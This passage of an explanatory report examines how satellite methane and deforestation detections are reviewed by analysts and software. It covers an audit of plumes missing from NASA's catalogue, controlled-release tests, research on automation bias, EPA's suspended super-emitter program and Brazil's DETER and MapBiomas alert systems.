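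At one alert every two days, this comes to about 13 minutes of work a day. Searching by hand takes about 37 seconds per scene, or 81 hours for the scenes from those three months. Růžička and colleagues estimate that manual work takes 60 to 70 minutes a day, including outlining but not the later rounds of review. The comparison is a little unfair to the analysts because a manual search can also find plumes too small for Reviewer 0 to report.

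The difference will matter more for NASA's planned EAGLE-VSWIR mission, which will cover over 35 times as much ground as EMIT. Růžička and colleagues estimate that manual searching would then take at least five full-time analysts. If alerts grew in proportion to coverage, checking them would take about seven and a half hours a day, roughly one analyst's job.

Given these times, UNEP's backlog could take longer to review than the 1,900 hours estimated earlier, which allowed one minute per outline. If one outline in ten were ambiguous enough to need ten minutes, the total would nearly double.

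### The archive audit

For the audit, Růžička and colleagues ran the software on about 46,000 EMIT scenes from 2024 and 2025 with less than half their area under cloud. They used neural networks trained only on images from 2022 and 2023, so the training data did not include the analysts' labels for the audited scenes. The software produced 646 detections with a *D* below 0.3.

Reviewer 1 had outlined 399 of these. NASA had published 366 of them, eight were still waiting for review, and later reviewers had rejected 25. Analysts inspected the other 247, which were missing from Reviewer 1's labels, and judged 157 to be real plumes and 37 to have too little evidence for publication. They couldn't decide about the remaining 53, which included gas flares and flaws in the methane map.

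Růžička and colleagues say the manual process may have missed at least 25% of high-confidence plumes. Several ways of calculating this share give a similar figure.

| Counted as missed | Out of | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 157 judged real | All 646 detections | 24% |
| 157 judged real | 609, leaving out the 37 rejected in the audit | 26% |
| 157 judged real | 556, the 157 plus all 399 that Reviewer 1 had outlined | 28% |
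| 157 judged real | 523, the 157 plus the 366 already published | 30% |
| 210, adding the 53 undecided | 609, leaving out the 37 rejected in the audit | 34% |

The fourth row best measures how incomplete the published catalogue was, and the third is better for judging Reviewer 1's search. The first row understates the miss rate because its denominator includes detections that the analysts rejected. "At least 25%" is therefore a fair, slightly cautious summary if the 157 are real.

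The estimated share of plumes that Reviewer 1 missed applies only to plumes that the software could find with high confidence, which tend to be large. Analysts presumably miss a bigger share of faint plumes. Even for large plumes, the true share may be higher than the table suggests. The calculation is based on how many of the software's plumes Reviewer 1 also found, so it assumes that those plumes are a fair sample of large ones. But the networks were trained on plumes that analysts had outlined, so they probably miss some of the same kinds of plume that analysts do. The audit does not include plumes that both the software and the analysts missed.

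The audit's weaker point is that people again judged the answers. No one visited the 157 sites, and the inspectors knew that the software had flagged each one with high confidence, so they may have accepted some doubtful plumes. Their judgments would have been much more convincing if the 247 detections had been mixed with published plumes and known look-alikes, and the inspectors had not known which was which. Even so, false plumes would have to be very common among the 157 to overturn the finding. If a third were false, Reviewer 1 would still have missed about 21% of the large plumes that the software found.

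The audit also gives a larger sample for judging Reviewer 0's false alarms. If everything Reviewer 1 had outlined counts as correct, analysts accepted 556 of the 646 detections, or 86%, compared with 93% in the first three months of 2026. Chance could explain the gap. If the later reviewers' 25 rejections also count against the software, people rejected 62 detections, or almost 10%. That is still a low rate for methane detection, but an agency considering automatic notifications should plan for that rate rather than for the single error in the daily trial.

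### A second comparison

Google's MAPL-EMIT model gives a separate check on the same catalogue. In *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning*, Batchu and colleagues (2026) ran it on 1,084 EMIT scenes in which NASA had catalogued 1,689 plumes. The model found 84% of those plumes, but only 67% of the plumes it detected were in NASA's catalogue.

Batchu and colleagues say this means the model found twice as many plumes as the analysts, but the two percentages alone imply only about a quarter more. Finding 84% of NASA's 1,689 plumes is about 1,420, and if those made up 67% of the model's plumes, the model would have about 2,120 in total. It could still have drawn twice as many outlines if it often split one catalogued plume into several.

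A third of the plumes the model detected were missing from NASA's catalogue. Batchu and colleagues suggest that some of the missing strong plumes failed NASA's strict confidence rules and that analysts overlooked others. Some of the extra plumes may also be false detections, and comparing them with the catalogue cannot show which explanation is correct for a given plume.

The 16% that the model missed also show that people add something to the software. One reason may be that analysts have more information. Bue and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation*, found that some plumes identified by experts are hard to recognise from the methane map alone. They put much of their effort into removing such cases before training and testing their own models. Removing them makes sense for building a model, but a model tested only on clear cases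 will look closer to human performance than it is.

### Why the plumes were missed

Růžička and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the caution built into the review process, and difficult terrain. The audit supports these explanations to different degrees.

The rule that three reviewers must agree cannot directly explain the 157 plumes, because Reviewer 1 never outlined them and the later reviewers never saw them. It could explain at most the 25 that Reviewers 2 and 3 rejected. The rule may still have contributed indirectly, since a first reviewer who expects colleagues to reject doubtful plumes may stop outlining them, especially when each outline takes many minutes.

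Confirmation bias towards known leak sites is plausible, but Růžička and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how large the effect is, and the audit wasn't designed to measure it. They found plumes in regions where the catalogue had none, which could reflect this bias but would also be expected if those regions were harder to search.

Analysts also have good reason to consider nearby infrastructure. Rischard, Schissel and Niazi (2024), in *Methane leak or false positive?*, studied detections across the contiguous United States and found that the probability of a false positive depended strongly on distance from oil and gas infrastructure. But an outdated infrastructure map can mislead analysts. Růžička and colleagues say that reviewers are likely to reject methane in a wilderness area with no visible source, even though new construction or a pipeline leak can produce it.

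The analysts who judged the audit's 247 detections had the same habit. Some of the 90 they rejected or left undecided had no obvious infrastructure nearby, so the audit may have repeated the bias it was meant to reveal. Růžička and colleagues suggest accepting a good spectral fit as sufficient evidence in such cases. Comparing analysts' decisions on the same plumes with and without the infrastructure layer would help test for this bias.

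The evidence more directly supports difficult terrain as an explanation for the misses. Southeast Asia is cloudy, and methane maps of it are noisy. In Australia, quarries and mines often produce false signals, so an analyst who has dismissed many of them may dismiss a real plume too. Yet the software found these plumes in the same satellite data, so the data contained enough information to detect them. Reviewer 1 worked from a map that reduced each spectrum to one number. That map's limitations probably caused some of what looks like human error, and showing analysts the spectral fit should help.

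Time is another likely cause. An EMIT scene contains over a million pixels, and by the analysts' own estimate, Reviewer 1 has about 37 seconds to search it. Anyone working at that speed will miss things, even without a bias towards familiar sites.

### Tests with known releases

Controlled-release tests don't need people to judge the answers. Researchers release methane through a meter while satellites pass overhead, and teams analyse the images without knowing whether any gas was flowing or how much. These single-blind tests measure each team's whole method, including its software, not just its analysts' skill.

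Stanford researchers ran the first independent test of this kind at a site in Arizona, with collaborators from the University of Michigan and ExxonMobil, which also helped to fund it. According to Stanford NGI's *A new preprint, jointly supported by NGI*, the test lasted 19 days and covered five satellites, including PRISMA, Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8. The five teams correctly identified 71% of the releases, which reached about seven tonnes an hour.

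The next test, in autumn 2022, was harder because the releases were smaller, at 1.6 tonnes an hour or less. *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (2024) reports on 82 releases and six teams. The teams detected methane 46 times and missed it 41 times. They correctly reported no gas flowing 34 times and raised no false alarms.

So teams found only about half of the releases, but whenever they reported methane, they were right. This resembles NASA's catalogue, where careful reviewers publish few false plumes but leave out many real ones. However, the teams had only 34 chances to raise a false alarm, so raising none is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. As the first section showed, even a 1% rate can be a serious problem when leaks are rare.

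The teams also knew the exact coordinates of the test site, so they only had to decide whether there was a plume at one spot in a desert. NASA's Reviewer 1 searches a scene 75 kilometres across, where a streak of noise 20 kilometres from the site could cause a false alarm that the test would not have counted. The researchers asked the teams for their full methane maps of the surrounding area. The maps suggested that some releases would have been hard to tell from background noise if the teams had not known where to look.

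The largest test so far ran through 2025, and its results were published in *Nature* in October 2026. *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* (Heath, 2026) reports that researchers timed 481 releases at Casa Grande, Arizona, to coincide with passes by 11 government, non-profit and commercial satellites. Fifteen teams in nine countries analysed the images independently. On clear days, teams using dedicated methane sensors detected nearly all the plumes. With few clouds and moderate wind, they could reliably detect releases of about 50 to 200 kilograms an hour.

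That is a large improvement on the two tonnes an hour that analysts need for a 90% chance of seeing a leak in Sentinel-2 or Landsat images. Adam Brandt, the study's senior author, said the results should give regulators and methane producers "a lot of confidence". The results do justify confidence in the instruments. An operator can no longer reasonably claim that satellites cannot detect a leak of half a tonne an hour in a clear desert.

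The results are less informative about review. A team can detect most releases and still raise many false alarms, so a high detection rate does not show how often an alert from these satellites would be wrong. Plumes are also easier to detect on a clear day in the Arizona desert than in the cloudy regions and mining areas where NASA's analysts had trouble. And a team that knows it is being tested, at a site built for releasing methane, has good reason to look carefully at every image. Reviewers missed the 157 plumes during ordinary work, in which most scenes contain no large plume.

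### Experiments on how people search

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner studied how this difference affects people. They asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "no" and give up the search sooner.

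The effect also appears in trained experts doing their normal jobs. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested radiologists for *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a clinic's regular workload over nine months, so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same set in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer.

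This probably applies well to Reviewer 1, who also searches images quickly and finds nothing in most of them. The audit's 556 large plumes came from about 46,000 scenes, so at most 1.2% of scenes contained one, close to the rarest condition in the volunteers' experiment. Finds are somewhat more frequent when smaller plumes are included. The similarity between the 30% in these studies and the 28% that Reviewer 1 missed means little because the images and tasks are so different.

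If rarity is part of the problem, Reviewer 0 should help, because nearly every image it sends contains a plume. The danger then is automation bias, which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested with students in a simulated flight task (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). When a usually reliable automated aid failed to flag events, students using it responded to only 59% of them. Students without the aid responded to 97% of the same events, although the instruments showed them just as clearly to both groups.

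False suggestions also do harm. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

The drop would probably be smaller for methane analysts checking an alert, because they spend ten minutes or more on a doubtful one, consult images from other dates and pass their decision to two colleagues. The students' failure to notice unflagged events is more relevant. Reviewer 0 is designed to ignore small plumes, so the absence of an alert is poor evidence that a scene has no plumes. If analysts start to treat it as good evidence, they will search less carefully, and the catalogue could end up with fewer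 small plumes, though more large ones.

JPL could measure this by copying the mammogram study. UNEP's model developers already add simulated methane to real satellite images for training. JPL could place such images in Reviewer 1's daily queue without identifying them, count how many the analysts find, and remove them before publication. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to check that screeners are paying attention.

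## When a regulator reviews outside reports: the US methane super-emitter program

UNEP's and NASA's analysts check detections from their own organisations' software. In 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up a program to check methane reports from outside groups and forward the sound ones to oil and gas companies. Companies had to investigate and respond to these notifications, whereas MARS notifications are not binding. The program had barely begun operating when EPA suspended it in July 2025, and in October 2026 EPA proposed abolishing it. It is still worth examining because EPA wrote down how an operator can contest a notification, what counts as an error and how soon EPA should decide.

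The program covers "super-emitter events", releases of at least 100 kilograms of methane an hour at or near an oil or gas facility. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024) cites an EPA estimate that large, intermittent releases produce almost half of the sector's methane. According to *Super emitter program*, a page from OGCI, a group of large oil companies, EPA used section 114 of the Clean Air Act to require companies to investigate and section 111 to require repairs if equipment had failed. A large release from normal operation might therefore need no repair, much as some of the manure in Wisconsin was real but legal.

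### Who may report, and with what evidence

Any organisation, including a community group, may apply to become a certified notifier, according to EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Applicants describe their procedures, including how they identify a site's owner. They must measure releases from a satellite, aircraft or vehicle, using a remote-sensing method that EPA has approved. EPA also requires notifiers to keep records of every survey they conduct or sponsor, which would help an auditor see how often they found nothing.

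A notifier has 15 calendar days from the detection to report it. The report gives the date, coordinates, technology and estimated rate of release. According to EPA's guidance on identifying owners and operators, it must also name those of oil and gas facilities at the site. EPA set the search distance at 50 metres from the coordinates, which is small relative to the resolution of some satellites, such as EMIT, whose pixels are 60 metres wide. An error of one pixel could leave the true source outside the search area and a neighbour's well inside it.

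### What EPA checks

EPA first planned to let certified groups notify operators directly. The National Law Review reports that many commenters objected because a private group's message would have triggered legal duties. Under the final rule, the groups send their reports to EPA, which reviews them before notifying operators.

EPA's review is lighter than UNEP's, which holds back a notification until a third analyst has accepted the plume. According to EPA's *Methane Super Emitter Program*, the agency forwards a report if it is complete and contains nothing that EPA finds inaccurate "to a reasonable degree of certainty". The National Law Review describes EPA's review as making sure that the event really happened, which is more than EPA itself claims to do. EPA leaves most of the judgment about whether a streak in an image is methane to the notifier, and relies on having approved the notifier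 and its technology beforehand.

The check on the size of the release is stricter. EPA's *Super Emitter Program Form Logic* calls for an oil or gas facility near the plume and about 98% certainty that the rate exceeds 100 kilograms an hour. If an aircraft's estimates have a standard error of 25% of the measured rate, it would need to measure roughly 200 kilograms an hour, which is about two standard errors above the limit. A measurement of 150 would fail, even though on that evidence alone there is about a 91% chance that the release was over 100. EPA accepted missing some real events near the limit in return for fewer arguments about whether a release was large enough.

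Once a report passes review, EPA gives it a number, sends it to the operator and posts it, without the operator's name, on a public map called the Data Explorer.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A newly certified notifier can start reporting | 15 days after certification |
| Notifier reports an event to EPA | 15 calendar days after detection |
| EPA reviews the report and notifies the operator | None given in EPA's overview |
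| Operator starts to investigate | 5 calendar days after the notification |
| Operator finishes and sends EPA its findings | 15 days after the notification |
| Operator reports when a continuing release ended | 5 business days after it ends |
| EPA decides a claim of error | Three months, as a target |

An operator could meet its own deadline and still not start looking until 20 days after the detection, plus the time EPA took to review the report. EPA's 15-day deadline is not especially demanding, since the IEA's guidance for MARS says an operator should find the source within 10 days of hearing about it in urgent cases.

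EPA adds the company's name to the map later. When the operator responds, EPA posts the findings and confirms who owns the site. If the operator misses the deadline, EPA intends to post the name it reasonably believes is correct. A company therefore cannot stay anonymous by ignoring EPA, and one that EPA has wrongly identified can say so before its name appears.

### How an operator contests a notification

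An operator that thinks EPA is wrong can claim a "demonstrable error" by ticking a box on the response form, and may attach a statement and evidence. The rule, in a section reprinted by J. J. Keller, makes the statement optional but requires the operator to attest to everything in its response.

EPA's *How can owner/operators submit demonstrable error claims* lists four things that EPA may consider:

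- evidence that the event did not happen
- evidence that the release did not exceed 100 kilograms an hour
- evidence that the notifier did not use the technology it named
- evidence that the notifier knowingly gave the wrong date.

The list is not exhaustive. It does not mention naming the wrong company, probably because an operator can correct that in its ordinary response. The word "knowingly" is odd, because an honest mistake about the date could harm an operator just as much by sending it to the wrong day's records. EPA has discretion to accept a claim about an honest mistake, but it would have been better to say so.

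While EPA considers a claim, the map marks the event as disputed and under review. If EPA accepts the claim, it archives the event and removes it from the map. If it rejects the claim, the event stays on the map with a note saying so. The operator can then press a "report error" button on the website to start a further review. EPA may ask for more information or inspect the site before it decides.

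Removing false events is fair to operators, but it prevents anyone from using the map to work out how often notifications are wrong. For that, EPA would have to publish a separate count of the claims it had accepted.

Under the rule, failing to find the source on a later inspection also "shall not be proof, by itself" of an error. An operator needs more than that to have the event withdrawn, but it may report that it found nothing, with the required certification, according to the questions and answers for EPA's *Methane Super Emitter Program*.

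### A dispute over a leak that has stopped

Suppose that on 1 March an aircraft measures 240 kilograms of methane an hour above an oil tank. The standard error is 60 kilograms an hour, so the measurement passes the 98% test. The notifier reports it on 11 March, and EPA notifies the operator on 15 March. The operator has until 20 March to start investigating and until 30 March to respond. The operator's inspector visits on 19 March with an infrared camera and finds no leak.

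The gas came from a pressure-relief valve that opens when the tank fills too quickly. If the valve is still open about a tenth of the time, an inspector who arrives at a random moment will find nothing on about nine visits out of ten. An inspector would certainly find nothing if the report was wrong, and would find nothing 90% of the time if it was right. If EPA was 95% sure of the report before the visit (odds of 19 to 1), finding nothing multiplies those odds by 0.9, to about 17 to 1, so EPA should still be 94.5% sure. If the valve has stopped opening altogether, EPA learns nothing about 1 March from the visit.

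The same visit would be much better evidence if the leak never stopped. If an inspector would find such a leak nine times in ten, finding nothing should lower EPA's confidence to about 66%, or odds of 1.9 to 1. "By itself" is therefore the right wording, because a failed search is some evidence, but its strength depends on whether the leak was likely to last. If EPA treated every failed search as proof that there had been no leak, operators could dismiss most reports of the large, intermittent releases that the program was meant to catch.

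The operator's records from 1 March are more useful than the visit. If they show a jump in tank pressure during the flight, the operator should accept the notification and fix the valve. If they show that the tank was empty and disconnected all day, the operator has a good claim, though EPA would still want to check whether the gas came from other equipment nearby. The case is harder if the operator calculates that the valve could have released only 60 kilograms an hour. EPA would then have to choose between a calculation that depends on the operator's assumptions and an aircraft measurement three standard errors higher.

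If the operator files its claim on 30 March, EPA's target date for a decision is the end of June. An EPA inspector who visited then would have even less chance of learning what happened on 1 March, so EPA would probably rely on records. That is reasonable for a company that logs tank pressures, but harder on a small operator with no instruments, which might receive a false notification and have no way to disprove it.

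### How many reports there have been

In October 2024, nobody had applied to become a notifier and EPA had sent no notifications (Marsh, 2024, *EPA's Super Emitter Program*). Carbon Mapper applied that November, and EPA approved it on 2 January 2025. It is still the only group listed in EPA's *Third-Party Certifications*, which shows its aircraft technology as under review. The rule provided for conditional approval when EPA did not act on an application, which may be how the group was able to report.

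Carbon Mapper flew over the Bakersfield area of California on 9 and 10 January 2025 and reported seven events. That count comes from *Don't Let Third Parties Call Out Your Super Emitters*, a sales page from Qube, which makes methane monitors, and may not include later reports. EPA's *Methane Super Emitter Data Explorer* lists individual events and operators' responses. There appear to be no published totals for reports that EPA accepted, operators contested or notifiers withdrew.

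Nobody can therefore say how well EPA's review worked. Even if all seven reports were correct, the long-run error rate could still be as high as a third.

### The case against the program

Operators object on legal grounds that a private group's measurement should not be able to create duties for a company. EPA responded in 2024 by sending the notifications itself, so that the demand for information comes from the government. This only partly answers the objection, because EPA forwards any complete report in which it finds no inaccuracy, and an outside group therefore still largely determines who has to investigate. A fuller review of each plume would have weakened the objection but taken more staff and time.

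Texas challenged the whole 2024 rule in court on the day EPA published it (State of Texas, 2024). In March 2025, after the change of administration, EPA announced that it was reconsidering the rule, partly over concerns that some provisions went beyond the agency's authority (*Oil and Gas Regulations Powering the Great American Comeback Fact Sheet*, 2025).

EPA puts the burden of the 2024 rule at $18 billion, a figure that covers all its requirements for wells, valves, flares and storage tanks. The summaries of the new proposal include no separate figure for the super-emitter program. Each notification requires a company to investigate a site, possibly a remote one, and a false notification wastes that effort. With so few reports, the total cost so far must be tiny, though it could have grown as more notifiers joined.

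The worry about reputation is easier to understand, because EPA posts the location of an event at once. It withholds the operator's name at first, but a local journalist or a rival could often work out who runs the site. A company that disputes the event may then wait three months or more for EPA to remove it. The title of Qube's sales page suggests that monitoring companies think operators are worried enough about this to buy equipment.

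### The case for it

Oil and gas sites are often remote, and inspectors can't visit them all. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform, a policy group, told Oil & Gas Watch that the public "can and should help fill this gap" and that US environmental law has a long tradition of such help.

The best evidence for the program comes from Carbon Mapper. In its pilot aircraft surveys in several states, including California and Colorado, nearly half of the large releases it flagged to operators and state agencies were previously unknown, and operators fixed them voluntarily. Carbon Mapper is the program's only certified notifier, so it has an interest in the result, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that operators already know about their large leaks.

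The same result raises doubt about whether the legal duty is needed. If American operators repair leaks voluntarily when told about them, warnings alone might prompt most repairs. But the companies in those pilots may have been unusually cooperative, and states like California have their own methane rules. Worldwide, only 13% of MARS notifications draw a response. A legal duty should matter most for operators who would otherwise ignore a warning, and voluntary pilots provide little evidence about them.

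### The suspension

On 31 July 2025, EPA postponed the program until 22 January 2027. It used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, and took comments afterwards. It also stopped acting on applications to approve detection technology for the program.

EPA confirmed the delay that December in its *Oil and Natural Gas Sector Climate Review* (2025). The agency said it had met "unanticipated difficulties and concerns" in running a novel program, but the December rule does not describe them. Industry commenters mostly supported the delay. One opponent said EPA had relied on speculation and isolated incidents and had offered no data showing the program was unworkable. Others said the delay would increase pollution and deprive Native American tribes of useful information about large leaks. GASP, an environmental group in Pittsburgh, reported a complaint that EPA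 was putting industry's finances ahead of public health in *Trump's EPA Nixes Methane Rule Compliance Deadlines for Oil & Gas Industry*.

EPA replied that its view had changed with experience, and that it could not quantify the effect of the delay because it lacked data on the releases. It also pointed out that anyone can still send it information about a leak at any time. A voluntary tip, however, does not trigger the 5-day and 15-day deadlines. Under the program, operators have no duty to investigate until EPA notifies them.

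### The proposal to abolish the program

On 7 October 2026, EPA (2026) announced that it would propose to rescind the program. It cited "serious legal concerns" and called the program ineffective and unnecessary for meeting the Clean Air Act's requirements. The proposal followed on 27 October. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that other practices already give operators timely information to find and fix large releases. Rescinding the program would also end the requirement that states set up equivalent programs for older facilities.

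The legal concerns could be serious, but neither the announcement nor the fact sheet explains them. The claim that the program is ineffective is weak, and it would be fairer to call the program untested. EPA certified one notifier and suspended the program about seven months later. Ten months before calling the program ineffective, the agency had said it lacked data on the events involved.

Whether the program was unnecessary depends on how much operators already find themselves. In Carbon Mapper's pilots, "nearly half" of the detections were unknown, which is evidence against EPA's position, but operators or agencies may have known about the rest. Comparing outside detections with operators' own leak logs, site by site, would settle much of the disagreement. The program would have produced that comparison as a by-product, because every operator had to report what it found.

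EPA held hearings on 16 and 17 November, according to its *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry*. On 4 December, it extended the comment deadline from 16 to 18 December, as Headwaters Wire reported in *EPA extends comment period on oil and gas proposal by two days* (2026). Texas's environmental regulator had asked for more time, according to Inquisitr's *EPA adds 2 days to comment window on methane emissions proposal* (2026).

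As of 5 December 2026, the program remains in the regulations but is suspended, and EPA has not yet made a final decision to rescind it. The suspension ends on 22 January 2027, five weeks after comments close. If EPA wants to keep the program from restarting, it will probably need another postponement, because it took more than 15 months to finalise a much narrower change to the same rule, proposed in December 2024. If EPA does nothing, the duty to investigate will take effect again, and Carbon Mapper will be the only group certified to send EPA reports.

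## Deforestation alerts in Brazil: analysts, automatic alerts and enforcement

Brazil has gone much further than the United States in acting on remote detections. Its federal environmental agency, IBAMA, can forbid production on recently cleared land without visiting it, and since April 2026 banks have had to consult a satellite map before making many farm loans. A false alarm can therefore cost a landholder a season's income, and a missed event may allow clearing to continue.

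The National Institute for Space Research (INPE) produces the government's rapid alerts through DETER, a system in which trained interpreters examine satellite images. MapBiomas, a Brazilian mapping initiative, rechecks alerts from DETER and other systems against sharper images and publishes a report on each one it accepts. GLAD, from the University of Maryland, and RADD, which uses radar, generate alerts without analysts. Their alerts count as more certain once later satellite passes show the same loss.

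### DETER's interpreters

INPE launched DETER in 2004 to help the government control clearing in the Amazon. According to *Monitoramento oficial da vegetação nativa brasileira por imagens de satélite* (Almeida, Perez and colleagues, 2025), interpreters examine new images every day, INPE audits their work, and the results go to IBAMA and state environment agencies. The public gets the data a few days later. DETER now also covers the Cerrado savanna and the Pantanal wetland.

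DETER's interpreters find clearings themselves, unlike UNEP's methane analysts, who mostly judge what software has outlined. The interpreters use the shape of a gap, its change over time and the surrounding landscape to decide whether people or nature removed the trees. *Configuration Assessment of Deter-RT* (Reis, Doblas and colleagues, 2025) reports that every working DETER system relied on people reading images in this way as of August 2025. A month later, the state news agency, Agência Brasil (2025), described a newly launched version for the Amazon's natural grasslands and savannas as using AI to detect changes. Reis and colleagues had included monitoring of those areas in the DETER family, so the AI there probably assists interpreters rather than replacing them.

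DETER misses clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares (about nine football pitches) in the Amazon and smaller than one hectare in the Cerrado. Clouds hide much of the Amazon from November to April. Alerts drop in those months, and INPE cannot tell from the images how much of the drop reflects less clearing.

INPE measures exact areas with PRODES, a slower annual map that dates from 1988. It recommends using DETER only to judge whether clearing is rising or falling, but DETER can mislead even about that. In the year to July 2025, DETER alerts in the Amazon biome rose 4% to 4,495 square kilometres, as Brasil de Fato's *Uneven Progress* (2025) reported. For the same months, PRODES estimated that clearing fell 11% to 5,796 square kilometres (INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025)). PRODES covered the Legal Amazon, a larger administrative region, which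 may explain some of the disagreement. Interpreters may also have caught a bigger share of the clearing than the year before.

Both systems showed a decline the following year. DETER alerts fell 36% to 2,874 square kilometres, the lowest on record, according to *Decline in Alerts Paves the Way for Zero Deforestation in the Amazon* (Subtil, 2026). The PRODES figure fell 41.8%.

### INPE's attempt at automation

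Radar works through cloud, so INPE ran an automatic radar system, DETER-R, from 2021 to 2024. INPE shut DETER-R down because it depended on Google's Earth Engine platform. A successor, DETER-RT, has been running in pilot areas since July 2025.

DETER-RT first looks for the radar shadow that standing trees cast over a new clearing, then traces the surrounding area where the radar echo has weakened. Its developers set the thresholds for detection, which are stricter in untouched forest, where isolated clearings are rare, than near earlier clearings. As a result, the first clearing in a remote area will be harder to detect.

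Reis and colleagues compared nine settings for DETER-RT in 26 test areas. Their scoring gave false alarms twice the weight of missed events, because a false alarm can send an enforcement team to intact forest. In one area, their preferred setting still missed almost 80% of the clearing that PRODES had mapped. Radar can miss a clearing where felled vegetation stays on the ground or pasture grows quickly, and the signal sometimes appears only months later, when someone burns the debris.

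Most of the wrong detections were real changes other than deforestation, such as trees felled by wind, burned forest that was still standing, or changes outside the forest. INPE plans to validate DETER-RT's alerts against DETER's or have people check them against optical images. That seems wise, especially after DETER recorded 50,662 square kilometres of burn scars in the Amazon in 2024, more than twice the highest total of the previous eight years.

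### One alert's path through MapBiomas

For example, DETER's interpreters might flag a 20-hectare clearing in the Amazonian state of Pará on 1 June. MapBiomas imports DETER's alerts every 15 days and most other systems' alerts monthly. Its software first removes any alert for a clearing that MapBiomas has already published.

An analyst on the Amazon team then compares monthly images from Planet's satellites, with pixels 3.7 metres wide, to check whether native vegetation in the earlier image has been removed in the later one. If a eucalyptus harvest, a crop cycle or the dry season caused the change, the analyst rejects the alert and records the reason. Otherwise, the analyst picks one clear image from before the clearing and one from after, each covering at least 700 by 700 metres so that the surroundings are visible.

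Machine learning is used only after an analyst has accepted the alert. The analyst marks samples of cleared and uncleared land, which are used to train a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to draw a more accurate outline of the cleared area. The analyst also records the likely cause, such as farming or mining.

Software then lays the outline over public maps of protected areas, Indigenous lands, existing embargoes, clearing permits and rural properties. The property boundaries come mainly from the Rural Environmental Registry (CAR). A supervisor checks the outline before publication. Each property with more than 0.3 hectares of the clearing gets its own report, which includes the two images, their dates and any overlapping permits or protected areas.

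This process takes 30 to 90 days, so the report on the June clearing would appear between the start of July and the end of August. By then the people who cut the trees may have left. MapBiomas advises agencies that want to catch someone in the act to use the original alerts, and offers its own reports as evidence for enforcement without a site visit.

MapBiomas published 46,170 alerts for 2025, covering 984,794 hectares (*Relatório Anual do Desmatamento no Brasil*, 2026). Neither that summary nor MapBiomas' description of its method gives the share of alerts that analysts rejected. Analysts already log a reason for each rejection, so MapBiomas could publish the rejection rate for each source system. This would be one of the best available measures of how often DETER and the automatic systems raise false alarms.

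Missed clearings are harder for MapBiomas to correct, because its analysts only review places that another system has flagged. It adds clearings from PRODES to fill some of the gaps, and it has helped universities and research groups build detection systems for neglected regions. Coverage of grassland is still weak. The 34% fall in clearing that MapBiomas reported for the Pampa, Brazil's southern grassland, applies mainly to the region's forests.

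### Confirmation by repeated observation

GLAD and RADD check each detection against later satellite images instead of having an analyst review it. RADD uses Bayesian updating, which revises the probability of a clearing with each new image.

In an invented example, one forest pixel in 1,000 has been cleared, so the odds that any given pixel is cleared are 1 to 999. A radar pass shows a weakened echo over 90% of cleared pixels and 2% of intact ones, so each pass that shows the weak echo multiplies those odds by 45 (90 divided by 2).

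| Passes showing a loss | Odds of a real clearing | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One | 0.045 to 1 | 4% |
| Two | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Three | 91 to 1 | 99% |

By waiting for three satellite passes instead of acting after one, an agency would go from being nearly always wrong to nearly always right. If the satellite passed every 12 days, the third pass would come 24 days after the first, which is less time than MapBiomas needs for its fastest review.

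The calculation assumes that errors on different passes are unrelated. This is reasonable for random noise in a radar image, which should be gone by the next pass, but a flooded forest may stay flooded for weeks, and a harvested eucalyptus plantation will look cleared on every pass until it regrows. Repeated detections raise the system's confidence that the trees are gone, but they don't show whether the trees were native forest or whether a storm felled them. A MapBiomas analyst would reject the plantation alert after looking closely at the earlier image.

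At MapBiomas's sister programme in Bolivia, analysts review the automatic GLAD and RADD alerts. In Brazil, MapBiomas still uses GLAD for the Pampa. It relied on GLAD more widely at first, but the alerts are most reliable where trees cover at least 60% of the ground, and they missed clearing in more open vegetation.

| System | What confirms an alert | Role of machine learning or automation | Main gaps |
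|---|---|---|---|
| DETER | Interpreters, then an audit | Little or none in the main system | Small clearings, cloudy months |
| DETER-RT (pilot) | Comparison with DETER or a visual check | Automatic radar thresholds | Clearings with vegetation left on the ground |
| MapBiomas Alerta | An analyst, then a supervisor | Redraws the outline after acceptance | Anything its sources missed, especially grassland |
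| GLAD and RADD | Later satellite passes | Fully automatic | Open vegetation for GLAD, lasting look-alikes for both |

### What INPE's accuracy figures measure

In March 2026, INPE answered critics who claimed that PRODES makes many mistakes. Its *Nota sobre a acurácia dos dados Prodes* (2026) reports tests run mostly by outside institutions. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás checked 1,495 points in the Amazon against several years of images and found that the 2022 map was right at 98.8% of them. Accuracy was 94.3% in the Cerrado. In the Atlantic Forest, it was 99% for telling recent clearing from natural vegetation, but 88% when the test included older clearing. INPE concluded that accuracy was above 94% in every case, which overlooks the 88% result.

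These results are strong, but they apply to a map that interpreters make once a year, with a senior auditor checking every part. DETER's interpreters work daily, often with fewer images to choose from, and INPE's note gives no accuracy figure for their work.

Overall accuracy also tends to look high when events are rare, because it includes all the intact forest that was correctly mapped. New clearing covers well under 1% of the Amazon in a year, so a map that showed none would be more than 99% accurate by area. The testers guarded against this by deliberately sampling recently cleared land and the forest near it, but precision and recall for new clearing would still be more informative than one combined percentage.

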